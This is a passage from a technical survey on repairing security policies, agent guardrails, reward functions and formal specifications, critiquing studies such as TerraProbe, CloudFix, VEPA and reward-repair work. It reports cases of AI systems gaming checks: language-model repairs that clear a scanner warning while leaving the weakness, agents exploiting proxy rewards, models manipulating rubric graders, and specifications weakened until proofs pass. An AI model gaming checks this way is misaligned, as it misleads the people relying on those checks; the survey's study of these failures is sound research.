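| Terraform can produce a plan | 39.6% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| The plan can be compared with the original's | 38.5% | 42.7% | 47.0% |

Alsaid and colleagues treat the fall from 83.3% to 10.4% for Gemini, their main model, as central evidence that clearing a warning is a poor measure of success. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the prompt told the models to fix one finding and leave unrelated resources alone, so a perfect repair of a file with five warnings would leave four.

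The 39.6% is also weak evidence about the repairs. Plans succeeded for 24 of the 28 files with planted faults but only 14 of the 68 real ones. Many of the real files could not produce a plan even before the repair, because they depended on components missing from the test environment.

The most informative results come from three human coders, who examined the repairs whose plans were comparable and judged whether the weakness behind the warning was gone. For the main model, they also judged 31 more real files that needed extra scaffolding from the researchers to produce a plan.

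| Gemini's repairs | Judged | Weakness fixed | Warning cleared, weakness left | Warning still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Real files, no scaffolding | 14 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Real files, with scaffolding | 31 | 28 | 0 | 3 |

The main figure is 10 out of 14 (71%), compared with 9 out of 14 (64%) for GPT-4o and 8 out of 14 (57%) for Claude.

### Why 71% is not a general rate

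The 71% figure comes from only 14 files, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 88%. Selection is a bigger problem, because the sample included only files that worked in a bare test environment. Nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes involved the asterisk check. A file containing little besides a permission policy probably has few outside dependencies, which would explain why so many of these files were in the sample.

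With the scaffolded files included, the share falls to 10 out of 45, or 22%. Gemini cleared the warning in 55 of the 68 real files. Assuming that the scaffolded test used the same repairs, the coders judged 41 of those 55. Ten left the weakness in place, and the other 14 repairs were not judged. So roughly 18% to 44% of the repairs that cleared the warning (10 to 24 out of 55) left the weakness in place.

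In the unscaffolded group, all nine repairs that targeted the asterisk check failed to remove the weakness. Only one of the other five repairs was a deceptive fix. It moved a placeholder password into a conditional expression and left the original password reachable. A scanner owner could reasonably conclude that checks on a symbol's position are much easier to satisfy without removing the weakness than checks on what a policy permits.

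Those nine cases are open to doubt, however. In one, the repair narrowed the permission from all actions on user accounts to read-only ones, which removed the power to create or alter accounts. This contradicts Alsaid and colleagues' statement that every deceptive fix left permissions unchanged or worse. It is also unclear which check was involved. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* lists the matching number for a rule about missing records of network traffic, not permissions, so TerraProbe may have the wrong label or the wrong description.

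The other two models' results add less evidence than they seem to. Alsaid and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the models and conclude that the problem is systemic, but with 14 files per model, only a very large difference would have been significant. The counts also don't quite match, since the percentages in the first table imply that 41 of GPT-4o's repairs and 45 of Claude's reached the last layer, while the coders' results cover 37 for each.

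All three models are old, and each had one attempt. Alsaid and colleagues propose telling a current model the purpose of the check, such as ensuring that no statement grants unrestricted access to all resources. They have not run this test, so nobody knows how many of the empty repairs were due to the models and how many to the prompt.

### Checking decisions instead of symbols

CloudFix avoids the misplaced asterisk by checking a policy's decisions. The user supplies a faulty policy, a list of requests that it must allow and another list that it must deny. The system then works as follows:

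1. It translates the policy and the requests into logical formulas. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, works out which requests the policy gets wrong.
2. For each request that the policy wrongly allows, the solver tests every "allow" statement on its own. Any statement that lets the request through is at fault.
3. For each request that the policy wrongly blocks, the solver combines every "deny" statement with an imaginary policy that allows everything. If the request is still blocked, that statement is at fault. If no "deny" statement is responsible, the policy lacks an "allow" statement that it needs.
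4. A language model receives the policy, the requests and this list of faults, and writes a new policy.
5. The solver checks every listed request again. The loop stops when all are right or after five rounds, in which case it returns the best version so far.

Step 5 detects the asterisk even if a statement is split in two, as long as the list contains a request that only the asterisk would allow. The solver evaluates the whole policy, so the asterisk's position doesn't matter.

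Hall and colleagues tested this on 282 faulty policies that people had posted on an AWS help forum. They used CodeLlama-7B, a small open model now several years old. In the baseline, the model received the policy and the requests but no list of faults.

| Requests to satisfy | Fully repaired, baseline | Fully repaired, with faults located |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 136 (48.2%) | 237 (84.0%) |
| 20 | 149 (52.8%) | 170 (60.3%) |
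| 30 | 63 (22.3%) | 153 (54.3%) |
| 50 | 0 | 7 (2.5%) |

Locating the faults clearly helps, at least up to 30 requests. With 50, the model often produced invalid text until it ran out of space, though a current model would surely do better. A high repair rate can also be misleading. The 84% in the table comes from the loosest specification, and a user could raise the success rate just by listing fewer requests.

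The solver's proof covers only the requests the user lists, and ten or even 50 requests are a small fraction of those possible. A company with 200 employees, 50 tables and four kinds of action has 40,000 possible requests, before counting conditions such as time and location. Suppose only the payroll group may read the salary table, and the user lists a payroll clerk who must get in and an engineer who must not. The policy "everyone except engineers may read it" handles both requests correctly but also lets the marketing department read the salaries.

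Some of the failed repairs dropped a restriction on which network addresses could connect. Others left out an explicit "deny" or replaced the intended user with the account's root user, who has full control. The solver caught these repairs because they gave the wrong result for listed requests. Similar errors could pass if the listed requests didn't test for them. For example, if every listed request came from an approved address, a repair that deleted the address restriction would pass.

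Hall and colleagues tested for overfitting. They took one misclassified request per policy, made variants of it with slightly different resource names, and held back 15 of them. The repaired policies classified 84.9% of the held-out variants correctly, about the same as the 82.8% for the requests used in the repair. This is good evidence that the policies did not just memorise file names, but weak evidence that they are not too broad. If the variants are files that a user should be able to read, a policy that lets the user read every file in the folder will pass, even if the policy's author wanted to keep some of those files private.

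In the main experiment, a program rather than an author set the required decisions. It generated requests from the faulty policy and reversed some of the expected answers. Hall and colleagues came closer to real intent in a test using ten forum posts that had an accepted correction. GPT-5 turned each user's description of the problem into five to ten requests, which the researchers checked by hand. After repair, the average share of requests handled correctly rose from 46.7% to 86.4%. They report no comparison of the repaired policies with the accepted corrections beyond those requests, although a solver can prove whether two policies allow the same requests.

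### What repeated rounds break

Repair loops are usually judged by their best result so far, which can never fall from one round to the next. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) instead examines what changes between rounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote Terraform files from 458 descriptions of infrastructure to build, then revised them for up to five rounds in response to errors and scanner warnings. The study tracked 30 security checks across 5,968 of these runs.

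They counted a *security regression* whenever a check passed in one round and failed in the next. This corresponds to part of $V$, the set of new violations, so it complements TerraProbe's question of whether the old weakness survived. The difficulty is that a file can define several resources, and the same check applies to each. Agyekum and Santos therefore counted in two ways:

| Counting rule | Runs with a regression | Pairs of consecutive rounds with one |
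|---|---|---|
| Inclusive: some resource passed before, and some resource fails now | 823 of 5,968 (13.8%) | 1,103 of 4,440 (24.8%) |
| Strict: every resource passed before, and every resource fails now | 194 of 5,968 (3.3%) | 231 of 4,440 (5.2%) |

The inclusive rule can count a regression when the model has changed nothing. If a file has one encrypted storage bucket and one unencrypted bucket, and the model leaves both alone, the rule counts a regression because one bucket passed before and one fails now. The strict rule can miss real regressions, such as a model removing the encryption from nine buckets out of ten. Agyekum and Santos prefer 3.3% as the defensible figure and advise operators to act on the inclusive alerts, which is sensible if a false alarm does little harm.

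Both percentages of runs probably understate the risk for a file that goes through repair, because some of the 5,968 runs ended after the first draft or never had two scans in a row, and so could not regress. The percentages in the last column avoid this problem.

Rounds with an inclusive regression had larger rewrites, averaging 140 changed lines against 54 in other rounds. An automatic classifier, which nobody checked against human judgement, attributed 79% of them to restructuring, in which the model added, removed or renamed whole resources and lost security settings. About 37% of the inclusive regressions later disappeared, usually in the next round, although some checks kept alternating between passing and failing.

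Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after round three. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% in the first draft to 83.1% after round three and 83.4% after round four, then fell to 82.6% after round five. That drop is hard to interpret because files that passed every check left the loop. The average covers 3,151 runs after round one but only 1,029 after round five, and the files that remained were presumably harder.

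Perhaps more usefully, they observe that the loop never told the model which checks its last version had passed. Feedback that lists only the current failures gives the model no particular reason to preserve anything else. They suggest flagging each newly broken check or locking the parts of the file that already pass, but they tested neither. They also ran each configuration only once, on models that newer ones have since surpassed.

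### A gate for new warnings

In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) built a repair loop that does guard against new failures. It accepts a repair only if the file still parses, the targeted warning is gone and no previously passing check now fails. A rejected repair goes back to the model with the scanner's output, for up to two more attempts.

Between 32% and 50% of single-attempt repairs to 50 Terraform files passed all three gates, depending on the model and prompt. With feedback, the rate rose to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6, 70% for Llama 4 Maverick and 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Feedback mattered more than the choice of model, since Llama with feedback did much better than Opus without it. Twenty files for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines, were easier. Both Claude models repaired all of them on the first attempt.

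In one case, the fault was an unencrypted disk, but Sonnet instead changed a setting that gave the server a public internet address. The scanner still reported the unencrypted disk, and Sonnet fixed it on the second try. The gates worked here, but if Sonnet had both encrypted the disk and removed the public address, the targeted warning would have disappeared and no new one would have appeared, even though a public website might have become unreachable. A security scanner doesn't check whether the service still works, so a rewriter can get a clean scan by shutting something off, just as a program repair tool can pass its tests by deleting code.

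The gate against new warnings would probably have caught most of TerraProbe's deceptive fixes. Nine of Gemini's ten triggered a warning that the original file had not, although Alsaid and colleagues write that such fixes pass every automated layer. But the gate would also have rejected 16 of the 54 repairs (30%) that the coders judged good. Some of those rejections would be fair, because a repair that adds a storage bucket for logs may set up the logging correctly but leave the bucket poorly configured.

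TerraProbe offers a more direct test, a short filter that searches Terraform's plan for permissions that still apply to every resource. The filter finds all nine asterisk cases, but it was written after those cases had been studied, and TerraProbe reports no false-alarm rate for policies that need a broad permission.

Chauhan's gates compare the names of failed checks across the whole file, so if one bucket was already unencrypted, a repair could remove encryption from the others without adding a new name to the list. And because the model sees the scanner's output between attempts, the 92% success rate comes from the same test that guided the repairs. Nobody examined whether the accepted repairs preserved what the files' owners wanted. Chauhan calls this a priority for later work, though it would be hard with these files because they come from the scanner's own test suite and have no real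 owners.

### Limiting edits to an agent's guardrail

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to policies for AI agents. It describes a guardrail that examines each action an agent proposes, such as sending an email, and allows or refuses it. A language model first translates the action into a record with fixed fields, such as the actor, the data and the recipient. Rules then apply to the record without further interpretation. For example, a rule might refuse any action that sends confidential data to an external recipient.

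After each batch of actions, the system learns which of its decisions were wrong. A second model then proposes changes, which are limited to adding, deleting, rewriting, splitting or merging rules. A program rejects any version with an invalid rule, or with two rules that could give opposite answers to the same action. The conflict check is exact because every field has a limited set of possible values. It doesn't test whether the answers are right, so a policy that allows everything would pass it.

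To judge the answers, the program scores each surviving version $\pi$ on two sets of past actions. $F(\pi)$ measures how well it handles the ones that the old policy got wrong, and $K(\pi)$ how well it handles those that the old policy got right. Both run from 0 to 1, and the program chooses the version with the highest value of

$$\min\bigl(F(\pi),\, K(\pi)\bigr).$$

Ranking versions by their lower score discourages new violations but doesn't forbid them. Suppose one version scores 0.90 on old failures and 0.85 on old successes, and another scores 0.80 and 0.95. The rule picks the first, because its lower score is 0.85 rather than 0.80. An author who cared most about preserving the old successes would pick the second.

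Before a new or altered rule takes effect, the system counts the past actions that agree with it and those that contradict it, and estimates its error rate. The median estimate must be 5% or less, which requires at least 13 agreeing cases with no contradictions, about 32 with one and about 51 with two. This is a lenient standard, because after 13 agreeing cases and no contradictions, the model behind the estimate still gives a 49% chance that the true error rate is above 5%. The count can also include the cases that inspired the rule, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge makes it optimistic.

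VEPA was tested on recorded agent actions from three safety and security benchmarks. Of the decisions that every method originally got right, VEPA got 3.8% wrong after all the updates, while four other methods that learn from feedback got between 6.6% and 12.7% wrong. VEPA also made the most accurate decisions overall. The share of decisions that turned wrong directly measures damage from policy updates, much as Chen and colleagues' drift does for prompts. The results suggest that explicitly scoring old successes helps.

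The 3.8% figure is limited evidence about intent because VEPA started with an empty policy and learned from the benchmarks' labels of safe and unsafe, so there was no owner's text for the edits to depart from. The figure also combines two errors of very different severity. Newly refusing a harmless email is a nuisance, but newly sending out confidential files may do lasting damage. VEPA can require more evidence for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them, but the experiments used the same threshold for both.

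The evidence requirement also applies only to rules that remain in the policy, so if an update deletes a refusal rule, the deletion takes effect at once. The actions it covered then fall under another rule or, if none applies, go to the operator's chosen fallback, which in the experiments was a language model's judgement. The score for old successes should discourage such a deletion, but only if the record contains enough actions that the rule correctly refused. A rule against a rare disaster may have no such actions on record, so an operator who wanted to keep it would have to exempt it from automatic deletion.

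## Reward functions edited after the agent exploits them

A reward function is a formula for scoring an agent, not a set of instructions, and training adjusts the agent to earn a high total score. The designer usually finds out what the formula rewards by training an agent and watching it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a traffic simulation that rewards a fleet of self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles. The trained cars block the on-ramp, so nobody can merge and the highway keeps moving at full speed. The designer wanted short journeys and used average speed as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for them.

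When an agent exploits a reward function, designers normally edit the function, retrain the agent and watch its behavior again. This is the repair loop with a person as the checker, and a patch counts as plausible once the exploit no longer appears in training.

### A fine for riding backwards

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short track. Each move costs 1 point, and reaching the goal on the right earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each move to the right. Moving right then earns a net 2 points and moving left loses 1, so the bicycle can gain a point every two moves forever without going near the goal.

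Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 5 points for each move left. Moving back and forth now loses 4 points, and the bicycle goes straight to the goal.

The same reward applies in a town where one-way streets make it impossible to ride in circles. The goal is four squares to the right. A short route takes 12 moves (three left, seven right and two up or down), and a long one takes 16 (four right and twelve up or down). The author wants the bicycle to arrive in as few moves as possible. The table leaves out the 100 points for arriving, which both routes earn.

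| Reward per move | Track: right, then left | Town: short route | Town: long route | Best in town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 only | −2 | −12 | −16 | short |
| 3 extra for right | +1 | +9 | −4 | short |
| 3 extra for right, 5 less for left | −4 | −6 | −4 | long |
| 3 extra for right, 3 less for left | −2 | 0 | −4 | short |

The fine of 5 fixes the reward on the track but makes it fail in the town, where the unpatched reward had worked. The town therefore belongs to $V$, the set of new violations, but a designer who watched only the track would not see this. Fines of 2 and 4 would pass in both places but fail on some other maps, whereas a fine of exactly 3 works on every map.

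### Edits that can't change the best behaviour

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions to a reward are safe in this sense. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*. Then add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number usually just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a run that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the additions come to

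$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent gains each state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so the intermediate terms cancel. If the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ approaches zero as the run gets longer. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

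In the bicycle example, which has no discounting, the potential is three times the number of squares to the right of the start. A move right adds 3, a move left subtracts 3, and both routes through the town gain 12. If runs end, or nothing is discounted, the potential at the end must not depend on how the agent got there. Designers usually set it to zero. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to every way of behaving, so near-optimal behaviour also stays near-optimal, which matters because trained agents are seldom perfect.

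Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is harmless, but any other kind of change can make an inferior behaviour earn the most reward in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best under a reward, just as a harmless rewording doesn't change what an instruction asks for, so it can't repair a reward whose best behaviour is wrong. It fixes the bicycle reward because the basic reward (−1 per move and 100 for arriving) already expressed the aim, and only the bonus was faulty. The traffic formula measured the wrong thing from the start, so no choice of potential would have cleared the on-ramp.

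The guarantee is also easy to lose in practice, so a patch labelled "potential-based" still needs checking. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods that update the potential during training. These methods keep the guarantee if the reward for each move uses the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent reached it. Many training programs store old moves for reuse, and a program that later recomputes only one of the two terms breaks the cancellation. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how later researchers showed that a published method for turning any extra reward into potential-based form could change the best behaviour.

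### Repairing a proxy with comparisons

When the proxy itself is wrong, the repair needs information about what the author wants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues get it by asking which of two runs is better. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, also needs a *reference policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions and has nothing to do with access permissions. The reference can be a crude one, for example a program trained to copy a few human demonstrations. The method works as follows:

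1. Train an agent on the current reward, which at first is the unmodified proxy.
2. Record $k$ runs by the agent and $k$ runs by the reference policy.
3. Pair each of the agent's runs with each of the reference's, and ask which run in each pair is better. This gives $k^2$ comparisons.
4. Use all the comparisons collected so far to fit a correction $g$, a small neural network that assigns an adjustment to each move.
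5. Add $g$ to the *original* proxy and return to step 1.

Step 4 contains the main idea. Write $g(\tau)$ for the total correction over a run $\tau$, and $\hat r(\tau)$ for the run's total reward with the correction included. In each pair, let $\tau_w$ be the run that people preferred and $\tau_l$ the other. The method splits the pairs into those that the original proxy already ranked correctly, $D_{\text{right}}$, and those that it ranked wrongly, $D_{\text{wrong}}$. It then chooses $g$ to minimise

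$$-\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\log\sigma\bigl(\hat r(\tau_w)-\hat r(\tau_l)\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D_{\text{right}}|}\sum_{D_{\text{right}}}\bigl[g(\tau_w)^2+g(\tau_l)^2\bigr]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{D_{\text{wrong}}}g(\tau_w)^2,$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a difference in reward into the probability that someone prefers the first run. The first term makes the corrected reward agree with the comparisons. The second discourages any correction where the proxy was already right.

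If the proxy ranks a pair of runs wrongly, the method could correct the ranking by raising the reward of the good run or lowering that of the bad one. The third term penalises corrections to the good run, which pushes the method towards lowering the bad run's reward. This suits a proxy that gives too much reward for something, as most exploited rewards do. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as more comparisons arrive, so the method can still raise rewards if the evidence supports it.

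The second and third terms matter a good deal. One test used a toy garden where an agent has to water all the tomatoes but the reference policy waters only a few. Without those terms, the method gave high reward to everything the reference policy did, and the agent learned to water the same few tomatoes.

### Four exploited rewards

The experiments used simulations in which a known formula, the true reward, stands for what the author wants.

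| Task | Fault in the proxy | What the agent learns to do | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | one square makes dry tomatoes look watered | stay on that square | 361 |
| Merging on a highway | rewards average speed, not short journeys | block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Dosing insulin | puts the cost of treatment first | sacrifice the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | ignores their political cost | keep strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 |

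After two rounds, agents trained on the repaired reward did substantially better than those from every rival method in three of the tasks. In the highway task, they did about as well as agents whose reward the system had learned from scratch using the same kind of comparisons. By the end, no rival was ahead in any task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the main comparison with nine independent runs per method, and the advantage was statistically significant at some point in every task except the highway task.

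The garden example shows why repairing a flawed proxy reward can work better than learning a reward from scratch. In many of the comparisons used to learn from scratch, the better run visited more tomatoes. After about 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward favored standing on a tomato square, so the agent stayed on one tomato. The written proxy already accounted for a tomato needing water only once, so the repair only had to correct for the misleading square.

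A program, not a person, made these comparisons by sampling them from the true reward with some random error, so the results show how well the method recovers an aim when the judge knows that aim very well. In the garden task, doubling the noise (so that a pair judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time) made the agent perform worse. At a minute per comparison, a person would need 104 hours to judge the 6,241 pairs in one round of the pandemic task. Those pairs come from only 158 runs, however, so an expert could finish much sooner by ranking the runs directly.

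Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that their method never uses privileged access to the true reward. But they tuned the networks for both approaches on comparisons that included runs by an agent trained on the true reward, which a designer working on a real problem would not have.

### What the reference policy can and can't do

The reference policy mainly has to do something different from the exploit, so that people have two distinct behaviors to compare. It doesn't have to be good, since replacing it with an untrained policy that acts roughly at random left the results largely unchanged.

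The repair can miss good options that the agent never tries. Suppose an agent chooses among four roads, and the proxy gives north a reward of 10, east 6, south 5 and west 4. Their true values, in the same order, are 0, 5, 3 and 9, and the reference policy always goes south. In the first round the agent goes north, people prefer south, and the correction lowers north's reward below 5. In the second round the agent goes east. People prefer east to south, and the proxy already ranks them that way, so the correction stops. The agent never tries west, the best road. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example and describe a version that deliberately explores further, but they did not use that version in the main experiments.

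Once the agent's behaviour stops changing between rounds, it is provably at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free judgements covering every pair of possible runs, and the guarantee is weak if the reference policy acts at random. It also doesn't compare the repaired agent with the old one, so it can't rule out new violations.

The experiments don't rule them out either, because they report average scores. A new insulin controller could score better on average than the old one and still harm a few simulated patients whom the old one treated well. The second term in the objective should discourage this, but only for kinds of run that appear in the comparisons.

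A repaired reward can also fail again when agents train on it for longer. In the insulin task, agents that trained on the final reward for much longer than the agents used in the repair eventually got worse. This did not happen with the highway and pandemic rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training the final agent for no longer than the agents in the repair loop. This is sensible, but it limits how far a repaired reward can be optimised.

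### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A designer could also compare the old and new formulas without training an agent. Comparing the numbers they assign doesn't work, because doubling a reward changes the numbers but not the behaviour. Comparing trained agents can mislead too. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a designer who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on that reward goes to A, as it should, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the designer's last choice.

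Their measure, EPIC, first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr],$$

where $a$ is the action taken, and the average runs over randomly chosen states $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$. Two rewards that differ only by shaping become identical. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two results over a chosen set of moves, and the distance is

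$$\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}.$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. If the author's rewards for reaching A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, and the faulty ones are 3, 1 and 2, then the Pearson correlation $\rho$ is 0.5 with equal weight on each state, and the distance is also 0.5. EPIC therefore detects the fault, whereas watching the agent would not reveal it while A was available, because both reward functions rank A highest.

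Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent loses by optimising one reward when the other is correct. The loss is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\times\text{distance},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward and $K$ grows if the chosen moves poorly represent those that the agents make. With 100 states, 4 actions and equal weight on every move, $K$ can be as high as 40,000. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the distance then gets multiplied by 64 million times the size of the reward, so a distance of 0.01 guarantees nothing of practical use.

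Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that the bound covers only agents that behave optimally, and that EPIC gives no guarantee in either direction for the kind of loss they think matters. Their STARC distances also remove shaping and differences of scale, but they account for how the environment responds to actions. A STARC distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all possible behaviours identically in that environment. A small distance limits the worst possible loss, and a large one means that a serious loss is possible. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that almost all reward functions are about 0.5 apart under the version it uses, so a distance of 0.4 is hardly closer than chance.

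The stronger guarantee applies to only one environment, so a STARC distance measured on the bicycle's track implies nothing about the town. EPIC doesn't depend on how the environment works, so it can score moves that are impossible in training but might become possible later.

Neither distance shows whether a patch improved the reward. A distance of 0 between the old reward and the new one means that the patch repaired nothing, but a larger distance could come from a good change or a bad one. To tell which, a designer would have to measure each reward's distance from the true one, which is seldom available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning several rewards by different methods and trusting those that cluster together. But different methods can share a mistake, as the program patches combined by voting in Smith and colleagues' experiment did. A distance is more useful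 for catching unintended changes. If a designer meant to change one small thing and the distance is large, the patch should be checked again.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2017, called inverse reward design. The agent doesn't take the written reward $\hat R$ literally. It treats $\hat R$ as a clue to the true reward $R^*$, written by someone who had particular training environments $M$ in mind, and applies Bayes' rule:

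$$P(R^* \mid \hat R, M) \;\propto\; P(\hat R \mid R^*, M)\,P(R^*).$$

The term $P(\hat R \mid R^*, M)$ is high if an agent that optimises $\hat R$ in $M$ scores well under $R^*$, on the assumption that designers tend to keep rewards that work where they test them.

Suppose a designer tunes a delivery robot's reward on maps with only grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. If the robot takes the reward function literally, lava has a reward of zero, so it drives across. Under inverse reward design, lava's reward could be almost anything, because no value would have made a difference on the training maps. A cautious planner picks the route with the best worst case, so it goes around the lava. In this report's terms, the method represents the uncertainty that the text leaves about $I(x)$ in situations its author never considered.

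The weak point of inverse reward design is its assumption that the written reward works in the training environments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this doesn't hold in their four tasks, where the agent exploits the proxy in the same setting the designer wrote it for. The method therefore seems better suited to a reward that has passed its tests and will be used in a new environment. The bicycle's fine of 5 is an example. The designer chose it on a track where any fine above 1 would have worked, so it is poor evidence of how heavily to fine a left turn in town. A robot can also be too cautious, since one that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid some harmless shortcuts.

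### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write entire reward functions. In *Eureka*, a system from 2023, GPT-4 reads a simulator's code and proposes a batch of reward programs. The system trains an agent with each one and scores the agents on a separate measure of task performance, such as how fast a simulated humanoid runs. GPT-4 then receives the best program and its training statistics and writes the next batch. On those measures, Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks.

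The method selects candidates by task score, so it preserves the author's intent only as far as that score expresses it. It would select a slightly faster gait even if that gait would wreck a real robot's knees. Nobody measured intent separately. Potential-based shaping doesn't protect intent either because, as Bahrpeyma points out, its guarantee covers additions to the task reward, not a generated program that replaces it.

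The more recent *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) compares model-written rewards with a known true reward. The researchers asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for the pandemic and insulin tasks and for controlling self-driving cars on a highway. They then ranked 500 runs by each written reward and by the true one, and measured how well the rankings agreed. Even giving Gemini 3 an extremely detailed description of the true reward often produced no better agreement than giving it no description.

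Splitting the job worked much better. Two models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agreed on a few measurable features, such as the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The system then made up pairs of outcomes, asked which was better, and used the answers to weight the features. The resulting rewards matched the true one far more closely, even when a language model answered the questions by consulting a written statement of the aims. This suggests that the models could roughly identify what mattered but were bad at choosing the numbers. A badly chosen number was also the problem with the bicycle's fine.

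The 500 test runs came from agents at various stages of training on the true reward, so they may include few of the strange behaviours that a faulty reward would encourage. A reward could rank all 500 correctly and still have an exploit that appears in none of them.

Developers increasingly train language models with rewards from rubric grading, in which a model judge scores each reply against a list of criteria. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, count rubric grading among the evaluators that a trained model can learn to manipulate. They warn that when developers update the evaluator and the model in turn, the two often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

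Developers patch rubrics much as they patch other rewards, for instance by adding a line that deducts points for padding after a model learns to write long answers. Potential-based changes to a reward are guaranteed to preserve its optimal policies. But if a whole reply counts as one move and the episode then ends, with the final potential fixed at zero, such a change depends only on the prompt and shifts the score of every possible reply by the same amount. A deduction for padding has to treat long and short replies differently, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, and a model trained on the new rubric may start leaving out detail that a user needed.

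## Specifications and tests weakened until they pass

A formal specification directs an AI system when a coding model has to write a program that meets it. It usually has two parts. The *precondition* $P$ is a condition on the input, and the *postcondition* $Q$ is a condition on the output, given that input. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition might be that the list isn't empty, and the postcondition that the result occurs in the list and no element exceeds it. A *verifier* is software that tries to prove that a program $f$ meets its specification, meaning that

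$$P(x)\Rightarrow Q\bigl(x,f(x)\bigr)\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

A proof covers every possible input, which no test suite can do. But it shows only that the program meets the specification. The verifier has no information about whether $P$ and $Q$ express what the author wanted.

### Two ways to demand less

A rewriter can make a failed proof of the formula succeed without changing the program, either by replacing $Q$ with a postcondition that more outputs satisfy or by replacing $P$ with a precondition that fewer inputs satisfy. Logicians call a more demanding condition "stronger", so the second change strengthens the precondition but weakens the specification. At the extreme, every program passes if the postcondition is always true or the precondition is never true.

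Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, give an example with both faults. A short Java method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this specification for it:

- Precondition: the character lies between "A" and "z" in the standard character order.
- Postcondition: if the character is a lower-case letter, the result is an upper-case letter.

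OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepts the specification. The precondition excludes characters such as "+" and "~", even though the method handles them correctly. The postcondition doesn't require "a" to become "A", and it doesn't restrict the result for a capital letter. A method that returned "Q" for every input would also meet this specification, so a coding model given only the specification could write that method and pass.

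A good repair has to loosen the precondition and tighten the postcondition. Telling the model to be stricter would fix the postcondition but probably make the precondition worse.

### Scoring what a specification rules out

One way to measure how much a specification requires is to add faults to the program and check whether the proof fails. The Completeness Rate, a metric from the earlier benchmark FormalBench, is the share of faulty versions for which the proof fails. Misu and colleagues computed it for three specifications of the letter-case method, using 33 versions with one small fault each.

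| Specification | Damaged versions that fail | Completeness Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty: the postcondition is always true | 3 | 0.09 |
| The model's | 12 | 0.36 |
| Exact: fixes the result for every character | 31 | 0.94 |

The exact specification misses two versions because their "fault" doesn't change the method's behaviour. The empty specification should score zero, but it gets 0.09 because OpenJML can't prove a range check in some of the damaged code, a failure unrelated to the specification.

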